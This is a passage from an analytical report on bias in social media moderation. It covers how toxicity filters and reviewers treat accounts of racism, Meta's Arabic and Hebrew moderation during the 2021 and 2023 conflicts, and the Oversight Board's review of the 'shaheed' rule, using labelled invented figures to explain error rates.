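If reviewers share the software's tendency to treat accounts of racism as toxic, they can reduce the number of wrongful removals and still make the disparity worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software flags 200 of 1,000 accounts of racism and 100 of 1,000 other complaints, and that none of these posts breaks a rule. If reviewers uphold 30% of the flags on accounts of racism and 20% of the others, they remove 60 and 20 posts. That is 80 wrongful removals, compared with 300 if every flagged post were removed, but accounts of racism are now three times as likely as other complaints to be removed, up from twice as likely with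 the software alone. If reviewers upheld 20% of both, they would remove 40 and 20 posts, and accounts of racism would still be twice as likely to be removed.

A platform's trained reviewers may do better than the users who flag posts, but user reports help determine what the reviewers see.

An earlier experiment seems at first to contradict the finding about people. In *Who Gets Flagged?* (2023), Feezell, Conroy and colleagues showed 2,500 members of a US survey panel four short imitation Twitter feeds. Each feed contained two harmless posts and one inflammatory post, written to offend without breaking the usual platform rules. One inflammatory post told a member of Congress to burn in hell, one called all police officers racist, one approved of torturing terrorists, and one wished Antifa activists dead. Participants ticked any post they would report. The researchers randomly varied the name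 and photograph so that the author appeared to be a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman, or was not identified.

The author's race and gender made no significant difference, and participants were no more lenient towards authors of their own race or gender. Each version of the author appeared in roughly 2,000 viewings of an inflammatory post, so the experiment would have detected a large gap but could have missed one of about three percentage points.

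The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Feezell and colleagues kept the words the same and changed the author, while Lee and colleagues compared posts with different content. People may treat a Black and a white author alike when both insult the police, and still be quicker to flag a post about racism. Feezell and colleagues' experiment can't test this because none of its four inflammatory posts described a personal experience. Its participants also said what they would do on an imaginary site, and their median age was 49.5, against 40 for Twitter users.

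The experiment gives reason to doubt human flags in general. Participants reported around 40% of the inflammatory posts, although the researchers had designed them to stay within the rules. One post, which wished that Antifa activists were dead, may have broken them. Two of the four posts were crude criticism of people in authority. Reporting also depended partly on who was reading. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report all four posts, and women were more likely than men to report the ones about the police and Antifa.

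*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, a 2026 study in several countries, showed people versions of a hateful post that differed only in their target, and asked whether the platform should leave the post alone, label it, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account. As the title indicates, people's answers varied with their ideology and how much they valued free speech. On a neighbourhood network, what happens to a post may therefore depend on the politics of the people living on a few streets.

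### What a removal does to onlookers

In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that just seeing such a post suppressed made Black Americans view the community, and their own place in it, more negatively. Lee's dissertation reports that onlookers felt more alienated from the community and the platform. A count of removed posts would not include this harm, since the people affected had posted nothing.

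The experiment measured attitudes, which may not predict behaviour. A person who feels less welcome may post less, leave, or carry on as before because the site is still useful for things like finding a plumber. The size of the effect in real life also depends on whether people notice the suppression. Researchers can make sure that participants see it, but on an ordinary site a removed post usually disappears without notice, and neighbours learn of it only if they had already read it or if the author complains. A platform that removes posts quietly would do less of this particular damage, but its decisions would be no fairer and would be harder for outsiders to check.

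Onlookers can still be harmed when a post about racism stays up. Several of the same researchers studied people who read a discussion in which someone describes discrimination and others deny it. *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial* (Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues, 2024) found that these readers disapproved of the denial but also adopted it. Polite replies denying that the racism happened don't break any toxicity rule, so a filter that works correctly would leave them up along with the post.

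### Rewording the guidelines

Lee and colleagues also tested a remedy aimed at the people who flag posts. When they reframed the platform's guidelines, people across the political spectrum did less to silence accounts of racism. New wording would probably have changed little if people flagged these posts only out of hostility to the subject. This suggests that some people flag them because they think the rules require it, perhaps because they read a rule about civility as covering any post that makes readers uncomfortable.

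A platform can easily try this, and it addresses users' mistaken flags, which better classifiers don't. But any wording that makes people more reluctant to report will reduce wrong flags simply by reducing all flags, as the definitions given to ShieldGemma largely did. The new wording is worth adopting if people keep reporting real attacks at about the same rate. The reduction in wrong flags can also fade once users have seen the new text a few dozen times.

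Nextdoor has previously redesigned its posting form to change how users behave. After complaints about racial profiling in its crime and safety section, and guided by Eberhardt's research, it made users describe details such as hair, clothing and vehicles before they could mention a suspect's race. Posts in that section fell by 25%, according to the US Partnership on Mobility from Poverty. Nextdoor's co-founder Nirav Tolia expected the remaining reports to be better. The lost posts may have been lazy or prejudiced reports, or useful ones whose authors gave up on the longer form, and the 25% figure doesn't distinguish between them. A platform that rewrote its guidelines and then saw fewer reports would face the same uncertainty.

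### How people change what they post

People who expect a platform to remove their posts may soften them, disguise them or stop writing them. Researchers find this much harder to measure than flagging, because they have no record of posts that people decided not to write.

The disguised posts are the easiest to study. A linguist named Calhoun, whose work The College Fix describes, collected examples of TikTok users changing words to get past moderation, many of them from Black, transgender and queer users. The examples show that users do this and fear removal, but not whether the original words would have triggered it. Calhoun notes that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation to check against. Some of the substitutions may be unnecessary, but they still keep readers who don't know the new words from finding or understanding the posts.

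Users often have to guess whether a platform has shadowbanned them, which means showing their posts to fewer people without telling them. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* reports on a study of marginalized users who believed this had happened to them and tried to find out. Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook have distanced themselves from the practice or denied it. Users have only weak ways to test for it. If a platform restricted 30% of an account's posts at random, a user who checked three posts would find all three unrestricted about a third of the time. A fall in views could equally mean that followers had lost interest.

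*Silencing&Surging* covers a much harsher setting, advocacy for Palestinians during the war in Gaza that began in 2023. It analyses 295 first-person testimonies and 85 documents from campaign groups and the press. People described censoring themselves and said that reductions in their reach came and went unpredictably. When opponents reported posts in large numbers and automated systems penalized the accounts, many supporters organized mass appeals, reposted copies elsewhere or moved to other platforms, so moderation made some people more vocal.

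Testimonies, like the cases that campaign groups collect, can't show how common each reaction was, partly because people who stopped posting and don't want to discuss it are unlikely to give one. Testimonies also lack a comparison group of similar users whose posts stayed up.

Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) studied how people disclose everyday racism on social media. They argue that its effects vary with a person's role in the encounter and with the situation, so people also need different things when they speak up. Lee and colleagues' findings concern people who were themselves targets. A bystander who reports racism she saw on a bus may write a different kind of post and react differently if it is removed.

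People also stay quiet for reasons other than moderation. Rho notes that some Black users keep their experiences of racism private because they fear harassment or expect others to dismiss what they say. *Exposure to Online Hateful Content and Users' Engagement* (2024) reports that hateful material has a silencing effect when it stays up, based on an experiment in Romania with Facebook content attacking Roma people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse* suggests consistent enforcement of rules against toxicity as one way to bring more people into discussions. A filter that discourages someone by removing her post about racism may therefore also encourage her by removing a neighbour's racist reply.

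Platforms could estimate the second effect from their own records. Two posts that score 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly alike, but a filter with a threshold of 0.7 removes only the second. Comparing what people post in the months after scoring just below or just above the threshold would show how much the removal changed. Doing this separately for people who had written about racism would show whether they withdraw more than others.

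## Arabic and Hebrew moderation on Facebook and Instagram in 2021 and 2023

In May 2021, protests over the planned eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood in East Jerusalem, led to eleven days of fighting between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governs Gaza. Palestinians used Facebook and Instagram to report what was happening, and many complained that the platforms removed their posts or showed them to fewer people. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and Meta hired BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, to conduct it.

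BSR (2022) had access that outside researchers lack. It interviewed Meta employees and affected users, analysed Meta's records of Arabic and Hebrew cases, and examined individual removals. But it published no error rates. It judged Meta's data too unreliable for formal disclosure, and nobody had measured how much of the content from Israel and the Palestinian territories broke the rules.

BSR found in its review that Meta's actions "appear to have had an adverse human rights impact" on Palestinians' freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and political participation. BSR's use of this phrase does not imply that Meta broke any law. The Intercept (2023) put the finding more strongly, describing the review as an audit that found a violation of Palestinian users' human rights, but BSR wrote that its work was not an audit.

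### A classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew

In May 2021 Meta had a classifier for "hostile speech" in Arabic but no working equivalent for Hebrew. Its software also had a significantly higher rate of proactive detection (finding possible violations before any user reports them) in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed the difference largely to the lack of a working Hebrew classifier and to Meta's rules on terrorist organizations, which partly follow US law.

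Meta reported a proactive detection rate of 97.6% for hate speech on Facebook between April and June 2021, as Human Rights Watch noted that October. This means software found nearly all the posts Meta treated as hate speech before any user reported them. The rate does not measure accuracy, since it would have been just as high if half of those posts had been acceptable.

Using a classifier in only one language can lead to more wrongful removals in that language and more missed abuse in the other. Suppose people write 100,000 acceptable posts and 1,000 abusive ones in each of Arabic and Hebrew. The Arabic classifier catches 700 of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 1,000 of the acceptable ones. In Hebrew, Meta depends mostly on user reports, and it catches 300 abusive posts and wrongly flags 100 acceptable ones. Arabic speakers then lose ten times as many acceptable posts, while more than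 twice as much abuse stays up in Hebrew. These figures are invented, but BSR found the same pattern.

| May 2021 | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile speech classifier | Yes | None that worked |
| Proactive detection | Significantly higher | Lower |
| Reviewers | Possibly unfamiliar with the dialect | Fluent, but Meta had lost some just before the crisis |
| Acceptable posts removed | More per user | Fewer, but some |
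| Violations left up | Some | More |

The violating Arabic posts that Meta left up included incitement to violence against Israelis and praise of Hamas. BSR found under-removal harder to measure than over-removal, and Meta had no specific figures for under-removal. Meta also didn't record which groups hate speech targeted, so it could not verify reports from Jewish organizations that antisemitic posts had increased during the fighting.

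### Reviewers who did not know the dialect

Arabic has about thirty dialects, which have no standard spelling and whose speakers can't always understand each other. BSR found that Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who knew the dialect, so a reviewer in Morocco might have had to judge a post from Gaza. On peak days in May 2021, Meta had up to ten times as many cases as usual, and it had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers.

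Some Facebook staff already knew about the problem. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents that date from late 2020, according to ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story based on the documents, reports that the outsourced Arabic reviewers were mostly Moroccans who seemed to have overstated their language skills. Contractors in Ireland told Sophie Zhang, another former employee, that they had to rely on Google Translate.

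According to the Associated Press account of these documents, human reviewers marked inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content "77% of the time". In another case, reviewers wrongly flagged a set of posts in Egyptian dialect 90% of the time. The 77% figure is now commonly cited instead as the share of non-violent Arabic content that Facebook's software wrongly removed.

It is also unclear whether the 77% is the share of inoffensive posts that reviewers marked as terrorist content or the share of posts marked as terrorist content that were inoffensive. If it is the second, reviewers may have correctly passed thousands of other posts. Reviewers usually see only posts that software or users have already flagged, so the figure can't mean that Facebook removed 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts. According to the same documents, Facebook had also erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals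 that users appealed, but people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong.

### How a classifier repeats its reviewers' errors

BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and because Meta trained the classifiers on reviewers' decisions, which probably included many mistakes.

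Suppose Meta trains a classifier on 1,000 posts in Palestinian Arabic, 100 of which break the rules. Another 270 contain a local expression that reviewers misread as support for violence, so they label 370 posts as violations. The classifier learns to treat the expression as a sign of a violation and flags all 370.

If Meta then tests the classifier against the same reviewers' labels, every flag looks correct, although a Palestinian reader would find only 27% of them correct. Training on another 10,000 posts would not help, because the reviewers would mislabel the expression every time. Random labelling errors do less damage because they aren't tied to a particular expression and tend to cancel out in a large data set.

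The classifier can then send more posts containing the expression to the reviewers, who confirm that they are violations, and those decisions become new training data. To break this cycle, Meta would need people who know the dialect to relabel both the training and test posts. BSR recommended better routing by dialect and asked Meta to consider a classifier for each dialect.

### The blocked hashtag

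In the best-known error of May 2021, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results while Palestinians were using it to post about Israeli police action at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Facebook said at the time that its algorithms had confused the mosque with the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group, but the error did not come from a classifier.

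BSR found that an employee in Meta's outsourced services had caused the mistake by copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the armed group and adding #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The software applied that list correctly, so a better language model would not have prevented the block, but a second person checking the list might have. Meta learned of the block on May 11 and explained it publicly the next day, five days after police had entered the mosque during prayers.

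### False strikes

BSR identified false strikes, which users received when their posts were wrongly removed, as a key problem of the crisis. Accumulated strikes made a user's whole account harder to find or pushed its later posts lower in people's feeds. A reporter could therefore lose readers for accurate posts that no filter had flagged. Users who didn't appeal kept the strikes. Violations of the rules on terrorist organizations brought heavier penalties than hate speech or incitement did, so mistakes under those rules also did more harm to users.

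Meta told users when it had made their accounts harder to search for, but not when it had reduced the visibility of their posts. A user whose audience shrank might not connect the drop with a removal the week before. BSR judged the effects of these errors more severe for journalists and activists during the fighting, when visibility mattered most. Some journalists also lost their WhatsApp accounts after Meta correctly acted against groups belonging to terrorist organizations. Meta restored the accounts once it learned of the error.

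Lower visibility could have causes other than a strike against the account. Two Instagram faults reduced the reach of stories worldwide on May 5 and 6. Meta also deliberately reduced the visibility of all heavily reshared posts in Israel and the Palestinian territories, whatever their subject. A user who saw a drop in views that month could not tell whether a strike, a fault or this general measure had caused it.

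### Bias without intent

BSR found no evidence of intentional bias at Meta, meaning deliberately treating some people differently. It did find "various instances" of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, in which a policy that looks neutral affects some people more than others.

One source of excessive removals was Meta's list of banned organizations. Meta relies heavily on US designations of terrorist groups, which focus disproportionately on Muslim organizations, and it bans praise of anyone on its list. Because Hamas governs Gaza, a resident who praises the local authorities for reopening a clinic could break the rule, whereas an Israeli who praises a government ministry could not. Better software or reviewers would not prevent this, because removing the post would be correct under the rule.

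BSR acknowledges that it had no data on whether Arabic posts broke the rules more often than Hebrew ones. If they did, Meta would have had reason to examine more of them, which would explain some of the extra errors. A higher rate of violations would not explain the missing Hebrew classifier or the problem with dialects, which were Meta's choices and shortcomings.

### Removed posts from May 2021

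In its 2021 report, Human Rights Watch described three posts that Instagram had removed for "hate speech or symbols". One showed headlines from three New York Times opinion articles, with a comment urging Palestinians never to concede their rights. Another was a photograph of a building, with a caption saying that Israeli missiles had since struck it and that the author's family had three apartments there. The third was a cartoon saying that Palestinians are oppressed and are not fighting a religious war. None attacked anyone for a protected characteristic, and Instagram restored all three after complaints. These cases don't show whether software or a user's report led to the removals.

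7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, counted 500 removals and restrictions on social media between May 6 and 19, 85% of them on Facebook and Instagram. Human Rights Watch could not verify that every restriction reported to such groups was unjustified, because it lacked the underlying data and Facebook declined to discuss individual cases, citing privacy. Facebook told Human Rights Watch that it had already apologized for how its actions affected people speaking about Palestinian matters, but it did not answer the organization's specific questions.

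Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, tried to find out how many such removals were mistakes. Starting on May 23, 2021, they asked Arab Facebook users to send in posts that Facebook had deleted, and kept 448 with complete text and details. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, without knowing that it came from Facebook or had been removed. At least seven of the ten found no violation in 53% of the posts and a violation in 33%. Two thirds of the users had appealed, but only 16 of them, about 5%, had won.

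Some of the removals were clearly errors, such as that of a post calling for Muslim women to seek education. Others depended on Meta's list of banned organizations. One removed post was a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the late founder of Hamas, which the annotators considered ordinary decency and Meta may have counted as praise. The annotators' instructions banned support for groups "engaged in terrorist activity" but didn't include Meta's secret list of those groups. About 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian armed or political groups and their leading figures, so the annotators and Meta probably disagreed partly about the rule itself, not its enforcement. The researchers also recruited volunteers through one author's Facebook followers, and people who thought Facebook had treated them fairly had little reason to take part. Only 4% of the posts came from Palestine.

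### The 1,050 cases of autumn 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed an estimated 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign that had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December. During October and November, Human Rights Watch (2023) collected 1,050 cases in which it judged that Instagram or Facebook had wrongly removed or suppressed content. Of these, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

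The organization had asked for examples in English, Arabic and Hebrew on its Instagram, X and TikTok accounts, and invited people of any viewpoint to respond. People emailed screenshots of the content and any notice from the platform. The researchers reviewed 1,285 reports and a few public cases. They excluded reports without enough evidence, reports about other subjects, and posts that might incite violence, discrimination or hostility.

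The researchers therefore judged every remaining case to be an error, so this collection, like those of other campaign groups, can't be used to calculate an error rate. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that Meta allows a significant amount of pro-Palestinian speech and criticism of Israeli policy.

The ratio of 1,049 to 1 is no better as a measure of bias. Human Rights Watch has accused Israel of apartheid, so Israelis and their supporters may be less willing to send it complaints. It also excluded any case in which its researchers couldn't confirm that the post was peaceful support for Palestine, which would tend to exclude posts supporting Israel. Meta's software did remove such posts, including a video of Hamas fighters abducting an Israeli woman, shared to raise awareness of the attack. That case reached the Oversight Board that autumn.

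The cases are useful mainly as evidence of how errors happen. Most of the posts were in English, so Arabic dialects can't have caused those removals. According to Human Rights Watch, Meta cited its spam rule most often, and Instagram and Facebook repeatedly removed comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" under it. Spam filters often look for the same text posted many times, and campaign slogans fit that pattern. Meta cited its rules on hate speech, bullying and incitement less often, but it removed as bullying a comment asking how anyone could justify killing babies and innocent civilians. In another case, a woman posted a screenshot of a message wishing that Hamas would rape and kill her, along with her scornful reply. Instagram removed her post under its rules on violence or dangerous organizations.

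Journalists were especially at risk of having posts removed under Meta's rule on dangerous organizations. Meta allowed people to report on, condemn or neutrally discuss a banned group, but it removed a post if the author's intention was unclear. A reporter who writes that Hamas has issued a statement, without adding comment, follows ordinary journalistic practice but leaves the intention unstated. Mai el-Mahdy, who worked on Arabic moderation at Facebook until 2017, told the Associated Press that the company treated people who posted about militant activity without condemning it as supporters. Human Rights Watch reviewed more than 100 screenshots showing that Instagram had removed reposts of videos from outlets such as Vice News and Al Jazeera, including reports on hostage videos. Instagram also removed a repost of a Turkish broadcaster's item about an Israeli order to evacuate a children's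 hospital, presumably because it quoted Gaza's health ministry.

Some journalists lost access to their whole accounts. Ahmed Shihab-Eldin, a Palestinian journalist with nearly a million Instagram followers, said in November 2023 that he had lost access to his account five times since October 7. Instagram suspended Leila Warah, a West Bank correspondent for the news site Mondoweiss, and restored her account after the site publicized the suspension. It then suspended and restored her account again. Let's Talk Palestine, which posts educational material, also lost access for a time, but Meta said it had locked that account because of signs that someone had broken into it. Human Rights Watch doesn't give a suspension rate for journalists or activists, or compare them with other users.

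In more than 300 cases, users provided evidence that they could not appeal a restriction, usually because the button was missing or did nothing. Meta told Human Rights Watch that its temporary wartime measures might inadvertently limit "harmless or even helpful content", and that it might not be able to review everything during busy periods. It also said that users outside the EU could not appeal when Meta made their posts less visible.

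### The lower threshold

As one of its temporary measures after October 7, Meta lowered the threshold at which its classifiers acted on hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the Oversight Board's decision on the abduction video, gives Meta's account of the change. It applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages and increased automatic removals. Meta had not restored the old thresholds by December 11.

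The exact thresholds come from press reports. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes managers tightening Instagram's filters after a surge in hateful comments. When such comments kept appearing, mainly from the Palestinian territories, managers tightened the filters again only there. Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which draws on the Journal, reports that the threshold fell from 80% to 40% across the region and then to 25% for Palestinians. The Intercept also reports the 80% and 25% figures. The Board's account confirms the lower thresholds but doesn't mention a separate one for Palestinians.

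Suppose a comment's score is its probability of breaking the rules. Among comments scoring 25%, Meta would remove three acceptable ones for every abusive one. If 1,000 comments scored between 25% and 80%, with an average of 45%, the old 80% threshold would have left them all up, while the new 25% threshold would have removed about 450 abusive comments and 550 acceptable ones. A comment scoring 30% would have been removed if it was posted from Gaza City but not from Haifa.

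A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians were breaking the rules. That alone is a weak reason to lower the threshold, because the old threshold would also have removed more comments as violations rose. A lower threshold makes more sense if the classifier scored abuse in Palestinian Arabic too low, and the Journal reported that Meta's tools worked poorly on the dialect. But a classifier that works poorly on a dialect will also give some harmless comments high scores, so lowering the threshold removes more of those.

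Meta told the Board that it had put safety first. The argument has force because incitement can get people killed during a war, there were too few reviewers to check everything, and wrongly removing a comment usually does less harm. But Meta was lowering the removal threshold for a group of users whose posts it already wrongly removed more often, according to the review it had commissioned.

To guard against false strikes, Meta withheld strikes when its matching software removed copies of videos that specialist teams had already judged to be violations. As the Board describes it, this exemption did not cover posts that the classifiers removed, where the lower thresholds made errors more likely.

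### Changes and findings since

BSR made 21 recommendations. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, reported that the company would carry out ten fully and four partly, study six and take no further action on one. By then Meta had launched a Hebrew "hostile speech" classifier and put expert teams in charge of approving the keywords on its block lists. The second change addresses the cause of the #AlAqsa error. Meta was only studying whether it could route Arabic posts by dialect.

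Meta's Hebrew classifier did not close the gap between its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that in some cases Meta's tools still lacked enough Hebrew data to work effectively. 7amleh reported in September 2025 that Meta had let inciting Hebrew posts spread, including some by Israeli politicians, while it restricted Palestinian content. 7amleh's own software flagged more than 2.5 million Hebrew posts as harmful in 2024, but that total, like Meta's, includes any errors the software made.

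Meta relaxed its ban on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", in July 2024, and in January 2025 it moved from proactively enforcing its rules against hateful content towards relying on user reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta denies that the later change increased antisemitism on its platforms.

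*The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026), a study for 7amleh, covers the largest recent collection of cases, 3,520 complaints that users sent to the group between 2021 and 2025. Activists, journalists and media outlets accounted for 46.2% of the 1,187 suspensions. Meta applied its rule on dangerous organizations in 71% of the 180 journalists' cases where the researchers could identify the rule. Meta reversed its decision in 926 cases (26.3% of the total) after 7amleh intervened, usually without a clear explanation.

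The reversals are strong evidence that many of these decisions were wrong. The 46.2% figure doesn't show that journalists and activists were more likely than other people to lose their accounts, because they are also more likely to know of 7amleh and ask for its help. The report's claim that reversals rose sharply after October 7, 2023 is also hard to use, because it counts 17 before that date and 330 after it, which add up to only 347 of the total of 926. Complaints from users can't establish Cristiano's conclusion that Meta's erasure of Palestinians is intentional, and BSR, which interviewed Meta's staff and saw internal material, found no intentional bias in its study of Meta's moderation in 2021.

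Government requests make it harder to tell why a post was removed. Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to remove posts for breaking the platforms' own rules, without a court order. It sent 9,500 requests between October 7 and mid-November 2023, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and an Israeli official said that platforms had complied with 94%. *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Israel also urged Meta to remove posts supportive of Iran. Meta has said that it treats government requests like reports from anyone else, but it doesn't tell users when a government asked for the removal, so users who blame a filter may be wrong.

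## Meta's removal rule for the word "shaheed"

Until 2024, Meta removed posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous organizations and individuals, because it treated the word as praise. This rule was part of Meta's policy on dangerous organizations, which featured in many of the Palestinian cases. Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board whether to keep the "shaheed" rule and conceded that it might be removing "significant amounts of speech" that praised nobody.

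### How the rule worked

Meta's list includes drug traffickers, hate groups and people who have committed mass violence, as well as the groups and people that the US government designates as terrorists. Meta banned praise of anyone in the list's most serious tier. Its guidance for reviewers listed "hero", "brave", "martyr" and heart emoji as examples of praise. The public rule gave the example "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr", about the Oklahoma City bomber, and the Arabic version translated "martyr" as "shaheed".

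Meta presumed that "shaheed" was always praise, so it did not apply its usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. A news outlet could quote a mourner who called a man on Meta's secret list a shaheed, but Meta would remove the report if the outlet used the word in its own voice. The public rules did not explain any of this, and writers couldn't check who was on the list.

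A removal also brought a severe strike. Facebook pages reach their limits after fewer violations than personal profiles do, so Meta expected the rule to hurt news outlets and widely followed pages more than ordinary users.

### What people use the word for

The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024), the advisory opinion Meta requested, lists many meanings of the word. It can describe someone who died in an accident, in a war, in a natural disaster or while performing a religious duty. It is also a first name and a surname. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the victims of the Christchurch shooting. Many other languages have borrowed the word from Arabic, and Meta's research found that reporters in Pakistan apply it to designated individuals without sharing their ideology.

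The Board described several kinds of post that Meta would have removed under the rule:

- a government press release confirming a listed person's death
- a human rights defender's account of the state executing a listed person without trial
- a photograph of a protest, without a clear caption, in which placards call a listed person a shaheed
- a complaint about the condition of a road named after a listed person

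After the October 7 attack, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed person or group. The study is good evidence of how people ordinarily use the word but weak evidence about the posts Meta was removing, because the researchers could see only posts that were still online, and Meta was deleting posts that applied the word to Hamas members.

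### How many posts it removed

Meta estimated that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It said in a footnote to its request that the estimate came from its policy experts and reviewers, and that it had not run a statistical analysis. Meta had better evidence that, in content it reviewed between November 18, 2021 and January 18, 2022, removals for the word were the largest single category under the rule on dangerous organizations.

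The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) later stated the estimate as a fact. In a statement welcoming the end of the ban, the Board wrote that "millions of users" had unfairly lost content, but gave no count. The number may well be that high on platforms of this size, but neither body has published the data that would show it.

### Why a better classifier would not have helped

A classifier for Arabic did the first review of posts under the rule on dangerous organizations. To apply the "shaheed" rule correctly, software had to find the word in any of its forms and decide whether it referred to a listed person, but it did not have to decide what the author meant.

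Suppose people write 10,000 posts containing the word. Of these, 1,000 apply it to listed people, including 200 that celebrate violence and 800 that are news reports, neutral comments or passing mentions. The remaining 9,000 are about other people, such as accident victims. A weak classifier catches 70% of the posts about listed people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A classifier that applies the rule perfectly flags all 1,000 posts about listed people and none of the others.

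| Posts removed | Weak classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrate a listed person's violence | 140 | 200 |
| Report on or mention a listed person without celebrating violence | 560 | 800 |
| Are about anyone else | 450 | 0 |
| Precision, measured against the rule | 61% | 100% |
| Share of removed posts that celebrate violence | 12% | 20% |

These figures are invented, but they show that a perfect classifier would help some people and hurt others. Families mourning accident victims would stop losing posts, while reporters and commentators would lose 240 more than before. Meta's tests would find no errors, because every removal would follow the rule. Human review wouldn't help either, since reviewers had to apply the same rule. A classifier trained on their decisions would also learn to treat the word as a violation, much as Perspective learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity,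 though here the labels would be correct under Meta's rule.

The Board made the same distinction between posts that the rule required Meta to remove and posts that Meta removed by mistake. It thought the rule also made mistaken removals more common, because reviewers and software that always treat a word as a violation have less need to check the context.

Meta was unlikely to notice either problem in its accuracy figures. It told the Board that it measured accuracy across the whole policy area rather than for each type of violation, so good results on other content could hide poor results on this word. It has since begun measuring types of violation separately.

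Some critics opposed any automated moderation of the word. EFF and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued in a joint comment that automated removal of words such as "shaheed" was neither necessary nor proportionate. Other experts suggested using the word only as a reason to send a post to a reviewer. The Board thought many such proposals would not work at the volume Meta handles.

### Meta's reasons for the blanket rule

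Meta had tried to replace the rule in 2020. It consulted 44 outside experts and organizations, but they could not agree on an alternative, and Meta made no change. Its main practical argument was that even if people reviewed every use of the word, it would often be difficult or impossible to tell what the author meant. Under a rule without exceptions, thousands of reviewers reach the same decision, and this rule was already in place.

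Meta also defended the rule on safety grounds, arguing that praise of dead attackers might encourage new attacks. It acknowledged that it had no concrete data connecting this kind of speech with violence, but cited three court cases. In two, in Denmark and the United States, the defendants had written of wanting to die as a shaheed themselves. Meta could ban such declarations without banning news reports about someone else's death. In the third, an Israeli court convicted the poet Dareen Tatour of incitement over a poem that told people to follow the "caravan of martyrs". Tatour denied that it was a call for violence, so the case also illustrates the dispute over what the word means.

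### The Board's narrower test

In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to stop treating the word itself as a violation. It accepted that some people use "shaheed" to glorify terrorists, but found the ban broader than necessary because Meta had other rules against glorifying violence, recruiting for listed groups and inciting attacks.

The Board was especially concerned about journalism in places where listed groups hold power or violence is common. A news outlet there may have to choose between using the word, as local custom calls for, and keeping its page. People who live under an armed group may also speak respectfully of its dead for their own safety, and Meta could mistake their caution for praise. The burden fell mainly on Arabic speakers and Muslims. The Board thought this might be counterproductive, since the UN Development Programme identifies exclusion and perceived injustice as causes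 of violent extremism.

Meta had offered two alternatives. The first required a reviewer to establish that a post was news, neutral discussion or condemnation, and then to check it for praise and signs of violence. The second required only the check for praise and signs of violence. The Board preferred the second alternative, partly because Meta expected the first to need more human review and produce more errors. But it accepted only some of the six "signals of violence" that Meta proposed.

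| Signal proposed by Meta | The Board's view |
|---|---|
| A picture of a weapon | Keep |
| A statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so | Keep |
| A reference to real-world violence | Limit to events on Meta's list, such as terrorist attacks |
| Military language | Drop as too broad |
| A reference to arson, looting or other destruction | Drop as too broad |
| A call for or support of violence against people | Drop because another rule already bans it |

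Under this test, the press release and the complaint about the road would stay up. The execution report would too, unless it mentioned a listed attack. Reports on killings often have to explain what the dead person did, which may mean mentioning such an attack. News items also commonly show a dead fighter holding a rifle. The Board therefore wanted the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation to apply even when a signal was present.

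This brings back the difficulty that the blanket rule was meant to avoid. Meta replied that it may be hard, at scale, to tell whether a post showing a listed man with a weapon is neutral discussion. The narrower test still requires judging context, but the decision depends on context for far fewer posts.

### The fear that praise of terrorism would spread

Some Board members disagreed with the majority, arguing that terrorist organizations do use the word to glorify killers, that this can help recruitment, and that this was reason enough to keep the ban despite its harm to free expression. Others thought that without good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals, Meta should err on the side of safety. The majority also lacked good data, but it gave more weight to the effects on speech, which Meta had admitted, than to a risk that nobody had been able to measure.

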